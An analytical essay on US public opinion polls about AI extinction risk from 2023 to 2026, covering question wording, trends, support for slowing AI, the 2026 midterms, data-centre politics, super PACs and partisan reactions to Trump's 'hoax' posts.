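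The description of AI may matter too. In January 2023 Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine a hostile machine, though its own poll also offered more answer options. The two pollsters got different results even when they asked nearly identical questions about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour, and Rethink Priorities estimated 70%.

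Large swings like these are common when people have not thought much about a subject. Rethink Priorities warned that some of its respondents might be giving "pseudo-opinions", answers they make up on the spot. Poll wording would have less effect on people with firm views about a subject such as abortion or taxes.

Embarrassment could push the results the other way if people who fear extinction don't want to sound unhinged. To test for this, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who said they believed it themselves. Some people may have hidden their own belief, or they may have overestimated how many others shared it, but the poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

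Most of these polls used online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, often for payment. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population by age, race, education and past votes, but weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. YouGov found in April 2023 that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. If panels contain too many AI users, they will overstate concern. But Rethink Priorities found that people who used the internet less tended to be more concerned about AI, which would make online polls understate concern.

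The use of online panels can't explain the highest figure, because Quinnipiac normally interviews people by telephone. Fox drew a random sample from a list of registered voters, reached most of them by phone, and also found a majority very concerned about AI taking control. Neither poll used YouGov's question, so they don't directly test its 46% figure, but they make it unlikely that widespread concern exists only among people who answer surveys online.

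### The trend since 2023

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-run comparable data on opinion about AI is rare. The wording effects above are large enough to create an apparent trend where none exists. Comparing YouGov's 46% from 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% from 2026 would show a 27-point increase, most of which could come from the change of question. YouGov's concern question is the best guide to the trend because its wording has barely changed.

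| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 (redesigned poll) | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The November 2023 result is from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the two for 2025 are from YouGov (2025). The late 2024 result is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which describes a survey with the same wording, almost certainly part of the YouGov series.

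Concern fell by about ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, which is too much to be chance. Media interest in the first warnings had faded by then, and millions of people had used chatbots without coming to harm, though no poll shows that either caused the fall. The recovery in 2025, from 37% to 43%, is less certain, because two polls of about 1,100 people can differ by nearly six points through sampling alone.

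YouGov asked again in 2026. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives. If liberals make up three in ten adults and concern among moderates did not change, the overall figure would now be about half, the highest in the series but only a few points above the first result.

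Broader attitudes to AI also worsened, and much of this happened before the events of summer 2026. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, a difference within the margin of error. The attack on Hugging Face and the resignations that followed may have worried people about extinction without changing what they thought of AI in general.

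There are few good figures on how people in other countries view extinction risk. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same month as the American warnings, but concern about AI's impact can include jobs, deepfakes and other issues. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls in Britain and the United States, finds that both publics may be more concerned than optimistic, but that results vary between surveys. No pollster seems to have asked people in many countries the same question about extinction, so there is no reliable way to tell whether Americans are unusually worried.

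### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Questions about what to do have the same problems, and YouGov ran an experiment on the wording of one. In its first poll of April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. That question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears, but no critics. In the second poll, YouGov randomly gave each person one of three versions. Support was 57% with a plain version that gave no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% with a version that added the critics' case.

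YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here, but with about 330 people answering each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five points. Support under the original wording also fell eight points between the two polls. This may be because different questions came before it or because time had passed since the open letter; YouGov noted that the first poll came shortly after the letter. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral wording with a neutral answer option, which 20% chose, and estimated 51% support and 25% opposition. More people favoured a pause than opposed it in every version, but support ranged from a bare majority to more than two-thirds, depending on the poll.

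In September 2026, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown in AI development. Fifty-five percent said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September.

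Politico's poll gave people a starker choice. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits, and 22% didn't know. People who wanted to slow development but not pause it had no suitable answer.

Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% of adults chose slowing down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Together that makes 77%, far more than Politico's 48%, because Quinnipiac offered the milder option of slowing down.

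CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a CBS and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, held on 16–18 September. Very few Americans thought AI should stop completely. This does not necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's result, because Quinnipiac's "stop" would end once the safety checks were done, so it was closer to a pause. Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also thought the United States needed to develop AI to compete, and to do so faster than China.

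Many people want both safety and a lead over China, so poll results depend on whether the question makes them choose. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. Quinnipiac found even more support, 86%, for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but its question didn't mention China, and few people object to safety standards in principle.

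In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe (Future of Life Institute (2025)). The institute is a campaign group and has an interest in asking questions that produce such answers. Its figure for a pause is well above Politico's, though its figure for slow development is close to Quinnipiac's.

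In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). NORC selects its panel members at random instead of letting them sign up. The result supports the online polls on the direction of opinion, but people can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular law.

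Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence would go further than any policy in these poll questions. People who want a slowdown, or a stop until safety tests are complete, may still expect development to continue, so these majorities are poor evidence of support for his ban. They are better evidence of support for the slower pace that the company heads themselves demand and for the testing that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want before release.

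## Whether fear of extinction affects votes

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI slowed down, but a politician has to care only if some of them would vote differently because of it. The Argument's poll of June 2026 suggests that few would. Although 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, Jain reports that only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list. The other figures follow by subtraction:

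| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the people who thought extinction likely ranked AI highly (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). This difference may be due entirely to rounding and sampling error. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't say extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

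The poll's headline overstates the result by saying these voters "don't care". Someone struggling with rent and medical bills could pick those as their two issues and still care about AI. But an election forces a similar choice, since each voter has one vote per race to cover many issues.

### Why people might expect extinction and rank it low

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays "theoretical" for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans wasn't clear until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. If voters give AI a low priority because the danger seems distant, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank it higher than people who expect it within fifty, and a visible accident should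 raise its ranking. The same poll offers some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI.

The comparison with abortion is limited because voters can punish a party after losing a right, but they could not do so after extinction. A smaller disaster would have to change their priorities first. Yank-Jacobs said he worried that this would take a crisis.

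Another possibility is that voters are sure of the danger but see no point in voting on it because they think no election could prevent it. In that case AI should rank higher as an issue among people who think the government could control it, and it should rise when a politician offers a believable remedy. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, in which 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. That result is about what would happen once somebody had built such a system, so these voters may still think it could be prevented. In the same survey 58% opposed companies building it, and people who expect humans to lose control of it have good reason to vote for someone who would stop it from being built.

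The belief may also be weak, with some people making up an answer on the spot, as Rethink Priorities warned. If so, their answers should change with the wording, which they do, and should have little connection with their other political views. The near tie between 7% and 5% could result from weak belief, or from almost everyone who expects extinction thinking it is decades away.

Finally, voters may not trust either party on AI. The Associated Press and NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, and 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Trump and Sanders had already taken very different positions when the poll began. Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax ten days earlier, and Sanders had introduced his bill to ban superintelligence the day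 before.

This could explain why fear has little effect on which party people choose, but it doesn't explain the issue's low ranking very well. People can call corruption a top issue while thinking both parties are corrupt. If fear of extinction has little effect because voters have no party to choose on the issue, it should start to change votes once the parties clearly differ.

More than one of these explanations could be true. A pollster could compare them by asking the same people when they expect extinction, whether they think a government could prevent it, and whether they would leave their usual party for a candidate who promised to try. Nobody seems to have published such a poll.

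### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

AI was a much bigger subject in the November 2026 elections than The Argument's poll suggested, mostly because of data centres, the warehouses of servers that train and run AI models. Candidates from both parties campaigned against them. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new rules on data centres after his Republican challenger accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for an open House seat after running advertisements promising to "stop data centers".

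In CNN's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. NBC reported 56%, the sum of CNN's two figures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says they were a major factor for over half of voters. The three networks were probably reporting the same survey, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm the result. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) says the polling firm SSRS questioned tens of thousands of voters on behalf of several news organisations.

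The question also let voters name as many factors as they liked. About nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of corruption (CBS News, 2026), so 56% is modest by comparison.

When voters had to pick a single top issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, according to CNN figures in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). These add up to 100%, so AI was probably not one of the options. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that nobody would have said so in 2024, which is a fair point about the trend, but 3% is still a small group.

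CBS News found that most people who opposed having a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still mostly voted Republican. A separate exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the campaign group that publicised the poll, wants politicians to believe that opposing data centres wins elections. Even if the figure is right, a party can lead on an issue without gaining votes from it, because many who prefer its position would have supported the party anyway.

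Local ballot measures are the best evidence that data centres affected how people voted. Reason counted 41 related to data centres, most proposing bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning, and opponents of data centres won all but two. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere in the midterms, so those three might have won without mentioning data centres.

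However, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis on X cited by Reason. Reason suggests that the message did little for Democrats because Republicans had adopted it too. Another possible explanation is that candidates who were already struggling were more willing to try a new subject. Before the election, campaign staff from both parties told the New York Post that messages attacking data centres were working badly.

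### Why the exit polls don't measure fear of extinction

The exit-poll question, which Reason and CBS News both describe as being about "AI data centers", mixed several complaints together. If that description is right, a voter who feared superintelligence but didn't mind the buildings might have answered that they were no factor at all, and a voter angry about noise might have called them crucial.

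People mostly disliked data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. Their main worry was higher electricity prices, according to Reason. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts between 2024 and 2026, which complained about electricity costs, land, water and the small number of jobs. Both parties became more negative over that period, and Republicans were more negative than Democrats.

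Someone who believes AI could kill everyone has a reason to oppose data centres everywhere. But most of the local measures could only keep them out of one town or county, and a company can train the same model in the next state. Voting for a local ban therefore makes more sense for someone worried about their water supply than for someone worried about extinction.

Pollsters have asked about control of AI separately from data centres. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated goals for government policy one by one, including human control of AI, protection for workers and less harm to the environment. Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to each of the first two goals but disagreed more about the environment. Agreement on human control makes it easier to pass a law, but harder for either party to win votes with the issue unless the other takes the unpopular side.

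Bryson Gillette's survey was also about superintelligence itself. Mousicos suggests that such fears could affect the midterms, but 58% opposition to superintelligence doesn't show how many people would change their vote over it. No pollster seems to have published a poll that both separates extinction from the other complaints and measures how much it matters to people's votes.

The Argument's figures allow a rough guess at the effect. If the 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly all had extinction in mind, and a quarter of them switched from one party to the other because of it, that would be 0.5% of voters, and the margin between the parties would change by one point. This could decide a very close race but not a national result like that of 2026. The group may have grown since the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, but even if it doubled, the margin would change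 by only two points.

### The AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. The industry-backed network, Leading the Future, said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. It has one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, plus a non-profit that can run advertisements without naming its donors. It wants a single national set of AI rules, which in practice would mean a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws, known as preemption.

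Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, co-founded the opposing network, Public First. It wants AI companies to be more open about their most advanced models, supports limits on chip exports, and opposes preemption. Amodei gave $1 million himself. According to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that draws largely on reporting by The Intercept, Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to the network, on the condition that none of it went to elections.

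Neither network's stated aims mention extinction, and their advertisements are a poor guide to what they want, because a super PAC uses whatever will hurt the opponent. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million on advertisements against the California Democrat Katie Porter, and the advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. One advertisement from Leading the Future's network attacked a New York candidate, Alex Bores, over his past work at Palantir, whose software the US immigration authorities use. Nobody seems to have published a count of the advertisements from either side that mentioned extinction.

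Bores's race was the closest thing to a test of whether AI safety wins votes. He had written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and Leading the Future made him its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against him, while Public First's spent about $13.2 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Bores had 35% and Lasher had 39.1%.

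This doesn't show that voters rejected his views on AI. The governor and the retiring congressman supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on his behalf. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. "Their spending really served to elevate the issue of AI," he said afterwards. But voters can dislike the AI industry interfering in their election without believing that AI might kill them.

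Leading the Future also backed Chris Gober, a Texas Republican and lawyer for Elon Musk. Gober won his primary in March. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but much less on the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Leading the Future had reported having $34 million available, but only about $2.3 million, or 31% of its general-election spending, went to competitive races. The Intercept's explanation for the drop in spending is that the industry had seen how unpopular data centres and AI had become. With so little spent, the industry's money had little chance of deciding the November results, and Public First's had even less.

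### Extinction as a campaign message

Some politicians did talk about extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, raised it in his victory speech. The speech came too late to win him votes, but it suggests that he didn't expect the subject to make him look foolish. Georgia was also one of the states where data centres were most contentious, so it is hard to know how many of his voters feared extinction and how many were worried about their electricity bills.

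A campaign could test whether fear of extinction affects votes by randomly assigning districts to see an advertisement about extinction, one about electricity bills, or neither, then comparing the results. It would need the third group because both advertisements might lose votes.

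## Whether dismissive language changes public opinion

When a party's leader mocks a warning, his supporters may come to doubt it and his opponents may come to believe it. If that happened with AI, concern about extinction should have fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats after Trump called it a hoax on 14 September 2026. Such a split could block remedies, because voters tend to resist proposals they associate with the other side. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. gives this as a reason to welcome the results of an October 2025 study of 403 Americans, which found that how conservative or progressive people were did not predict their overall concern about AI. Travis M. writes that this concern "has not been politicized" yet.

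A good test would be to ask the same people the same question about extinction shortly before and after 14 September, and report the answers by party. A fall in concern among Republicans alone would suggest Trump's influence, since everyone had heard the same news about Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon. A rise among Democrats would be harder to interpret, because Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence that month and they may have been following him.

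An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would show everyone the same warning, then show only some people a reply. The reply would either call the warning a hoax or give a reason to doubt it, and it would come from either Trump or an unknown speaker. If Trump's reply made Republicans doubt the warning equally with or without the word "hoax", the effect would come from the party cue rather than the insult. To detect a five-point change reliably, researchers would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group.

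Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor YouGov's 2023 test of question wording attributed a view of AI risk to a party leader. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tried citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, which could mean that conservatives distrust these three men or that they doubt the danger itself.

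### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Almost all of the change was among liberals. Their 19-point rise is too large to be chance, since sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about eight points even if each survey had included only 300 liberals.

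Trump's "hoax" posts can't explain these figures. YouGov had published its article by 15 September, the day after the posts, so it must have interviewed most or all of its respondents before they could react. At most, the series could reflect earlier and milder dismissals, such as JD Vance's Paris speech and David Sacks's attacks on "doomers" in 2025.

Those dismissals may have stopped conservatives from becoming more worried, though they did not make them less worried than in 2023. Suppose the news since 2023 would have raised concern by ten points in every group, but Republican leaders' remarks lowered it by eleven points among conservatives. Conservative concern would then have slipped from 45% to 44%, as YouGov found. It would also have stayed about level if neither the news nor the remarks had affected conservatives. Two surveys three years apart can't show which explanation is right.

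Liberals may have reacted against an administration they dislike and its enthusiasm for AI. But they could also have become more worried without hearing any mockery, because they distrust the people in charge. Someone who thinks the danger of AI depends mainly on who controls it has reason to worry more after their party loses an election. In a separate survey in early 2026, YouGov found that 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly.

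Another possibility is that liberals have come to dislike AI in general and now answer every question about it more negatively. An Associated Press poll quoted by Common Dreams found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans said the same.

Pew Research Center's figures also suggest that the change extends beyond views on extinction risk. Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's analysis. The gap had therefore closed more than a year before Trump's posts.

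### Why the gap varies between polls

Part of YouGov's 17-point gap comes from comparing liberals with conservatives, which leaves out moderates. Suppose three in five Democrats are liberals and three in four Republicans are conservatives. If those groups have the levels of concern YouGov found, and half of the moderates in each party are concerned, then 57% of all Democrats and 46% of all Republicans would be concerned, an 11-point gap with no change in anyone's opinion.

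Politico's poll of 13–15 September grouped people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election and also found an 11-point gap. The figures in The Blaze add up to 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Kamala Harris voters seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This grouping leaves out people who didn't vote, who seem to have been less worried than either group, since the figure for all adults was only 63%. The share giving the most alarmed answer, that destruction was almost certain, was 17% in both groups. Most of the gap came from people who saw a "significant" risk, 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters.

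Which party is more worried can depend on the subject of the question. In a YouGov poll conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In a Fox News poll of registered voters conducted between 28 February and 2 March, 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned about AI eventually taking control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. The figure was 61% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% among people who called themselves very conservative.

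The two polls used different answer options and sampled different groups, but these differences alone probably would not reverse the order of the parties. Losing control may sound to conservatives like a threat to freedom or traditional authority. In the YouGov survey, Republicans were also more concerned than Democrats about technology's effect on moral values (75% to 63%), while Democrats were much more concerned about its effect on inequality and discrimination. If this explanation is right, a campaigner could make AI risk seem like a worry of the left or the right by choosing which danger to mention.

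Questions about AI in general tend to show small gaps between the parties. In YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, majorities of both parties said AI was advancing too quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar gap in views of AI's overall effect on the country over the next ten years. The widest gap is in the share of people who consider the risks of AI "very serious", reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

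| Poll in 2026 | What the percentage counts | Republicans or the right | Democrats or the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18 February–1 March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 37% | 46% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | AI will have a negative effect on the United States | 36% | 41% |
| YouGov, online by 15 September | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 44% (conservatives) | 61% (liberals) |
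| The Blaze, reporting Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 61% (Trump voters) | 72% (Harris voters) |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% |

The table isn't evidence that the parties moved apart over the year, because pollsters asked different questions and grouped people differently from row to row.

### After the "hoax" posts

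Politico polled people from the day before Trump's posts to the day after, so its results combine answers from people who had heard about the posts and people who hadn't. In the poll, 61% of Trump's own voters saw at least a moderate risk, so he was contradicting most of them. Slightly more of his voters wanted to pause AI development (44%) than to continue it (40%). Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% did not.

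CBS and YouGov held their poll on 16–18 September, soon after the posts. CBS News reported that opinions about AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Expectations about work predicted them better, as people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. The AP-NORC poll a week later also found that supporters of the two parties had similar views on human control of AI. If Trump had quickly turned his supporters against the warnings, these polls should have found a clearer partisan split.

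In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, also with The Economist, opinion looked more split by party, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. This could be an early sign that Republicans were following Trump. But "risks" can include lost jobs and damage to the environment, and Democrats were already more worried about both before September. The figures also count only the strongest answer, so they leave out Republicans who considered the risks somewhat serious.

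Trump's posts don't seem to have reduced concern nationally. YouGov's headline for that poll described concerns as "rising quickly", and Quinnipiac got nearly the same result in late September as in March when it asked about AI's effect on daily life. However, a national figure can stay the same while groups move in opposite directions, for example if concern fell by six points among Republicans and rose by six among an equal number of Democrats.

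Small changes within one party would also be hard to detect. A poll of 1,000 adults usually includes about 350 Republicans, and the Republican results of two such polls can differ by seven points through sampling error alone. The September evidence therefore counts against a sudden collapse in Republican concern but can't rule out a fall of a few points. It also covers only the first two weeks, and supporters may take longer to absorb a leader's position, especially if they first come across it in a column or podcast.

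One such column, *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), appeared on the conservative website Townhall on 18 September. The writer cited Politico's poll as evidence that many Americans were falling for an "anti-AI information operation", and praised Trump for calling the panic a hoax. Readers who had missed Trump's posts could learn his position from the column. The writer also argued, as Trump's posts had not, that a good leader sometimes has to defy majority opinion, and so accepted that the majority disagreed with Trump.

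### How far Republicans follow Trump on AI

Data centres offer a rough test of Trump's influence, because he has supported them throughout his second term. In January 2025 he stood beside Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Republican opposition to data centres in their own areas still rose, from 39% in February and March 2026 to 54% in June and July. Among Democrats it rose from 57% to 69%.

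The center interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds, so this shift was mostly due to people changing their minds rather than to differences in the sample. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI also rose slightly, from 53% to 58%, though a change of that size could be due to chance. Both shifts were away from the position of Trump and his advisers.

People can see the effect of a data centre on their electricity bill, and they may trust the bill more than the president. Nobody can check the probability of extinction this way, so a leader's statements could influence people more on that question. Republicans' independence from Trump over data centres is therefore only limited evidence that they would ignore him on extinction.

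In a University of Massachusetts poll reported by IBTimes UK, 23% of Americans said Trump had handled AI well and 57% said he had handled it poorly. About a third of American adults call themselves Republicans. Even if everyone who said he had handled AI well was a Republican, at least three in ten Republicans did not say so.

Republicans still trust their own party more than the Democrats on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 84% of Republicans chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. Overall, Democrats led by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. Republican politicians could probably still influence their voters on AI, but when Trump dismisses the risks, he has to persuade voters who are already worried.

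### Left and right in Britain

British research helps show whether people on the left and right would see AI differently without Trump. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) published their analysis in *Artificial intelligence* more than a year before his "hoax" posts. They sorted people by their answers to a standard set of questions about political values, not by party, and compared the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third.

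Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Each use's score was its benefit rating minus its concern rating, on a scale from −3 to +3. The right-wing group's scores were higher than the left-wing group's for seven of the eight uses and the same for driverless cars. The largest difference was over using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare payments, which scored −0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Facial recognition by the police scored 0.8 on the left and 1.5 on the right.

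People on the left differed from those on the right mostly in being more worried. For example, 36% of people on the left and 35% on the right thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, but 68% on the left and 59% on the right were concerned about them. Most of the links between political values and views on AI were fairly weak, but they remained after the researchers allowed for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. People with left-wing views cared more about fairness, which could explain why they worried more about AI judging benefit claims.

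Some of the American gap may have the same source. If left-wing people worry more about unfair treatment by machines, they will tend to be gloomier about AI whatever a president says. But Sippy and colleagues did not ask about extinction, and concern about fairness gives people little reason to expect extinction. Their study better explains why American liberals dislike AI in general than why so many more of them now fear human extinction.

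The two countries differ more clearly over regulation. In Britain, support for regulating AI was equally high on the left and right. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in June and July 2026 that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. That 22-point gap is more than four times the gap in the same survey over whether AI would harm the country. The partisan gap on regulation fits earlier American research that Sippy and colleagues cite, in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but to oppose government oversight.

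A Republican who hears Trump call the danger a hoax may therefore still believe in the danger but use his remark as a reason to oppose a law they already disliked. Polls that measure only concern would not detect this effect.

### Climate change and COVID-19 as analogies

In 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, political scientists at Brigham Young University, ran an experiment on party cues using policies on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. They told some people about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was Trump's, especially strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics. The experiment shows that Trump can move his supporters on policies, but it didn't test whether he can change their estimate of a danger, or whether mockery works better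 than a plain statement.

Climate change is a closer analogy because politicians also used the word "hoax" about it. In a 2003 speech, the Republican senator James Inhofe suggested that man-made global warming might be "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people". The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright compared Gallup polls from before and after the speech. In 1997, 48% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 42% and 76%. As with AI, most of the gap opened because the left became more worried.

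Inhofe's mockery may have had little to do with Republicans' growing scepticism about climate change. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, was by then the best-known climate campaigner, and his film about it came out in 2006. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican sceptics. They concluded that Republicans became more sceptical partly in reaction to those Democrats. If the same happens with AI, Sanders's support for a ban could make Republicans doubt the risk even if Trump never mentions it again.

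The AI debate differs from the climate debate in who is giving the warning. Oil companies had a financial reason to encourage doubt about warming, and scientists outside the industry supplied most of the evidence. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the heads of AI companies, whom both parties distrust. In his posts, Trump attacks those executives while defending their industry from regulation, which is a more confusing cue than a politician siding with oil companies against environmentalists. The split over climate change also took about a decade to develop, so polls from two weeks in September could easily miss the start of a similar split over AI.

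The writer at Townhall prefers to compare warnings about AI to COVID-19, calling them a "digital COVID-19". Trump also used the word "hoax" at a rally on 28 February 2020, when he said that Democrats were politicising the virus and called this "their new hoax". He later said he had meant their criticism of him, not the disease.

The best evidence that playing down COVID-19 changed behaviour comes from comparing the viewers of two Fox News presenters. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity played down the danger until mid-March. Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists found that Hannity's viewers changed their habits later than Carlson's, and that areas where Hannity was relatively more popular had more cases and deaths in the first weeks. Both men were conservatives on the same channel, so party loyalty alone can't explain the difference, and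 what they said about the danger seems to have mattered.

Leaders could also make supporters more cautious. In a 2021 experiment, unvaccinated Republicans who saw Trump and other Republicans endorse the COVID-19 vaccine said they were more likely to get it than those who saw Democrats endorse it. The effect was modest, about seven percentage points. That August, part of the crowd at Trump's own rally in Alabama booed when he recommended the vaccine.

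Within months of the COVID-19 outbreak, most Americans knew somebody who had caught the virus and could compare that experience with what politicians had told them. Nobody will be able to do this with extinction, which would make Trump's claim harder to disprove. On the other hand, COVID-19 forced people to decide every day whether to go out or wear a mask, so they had to listen to someone. Most people make no daily decisions based on whether AI might kill everyone, and many could hear the word "hoax" without giving it any thought.

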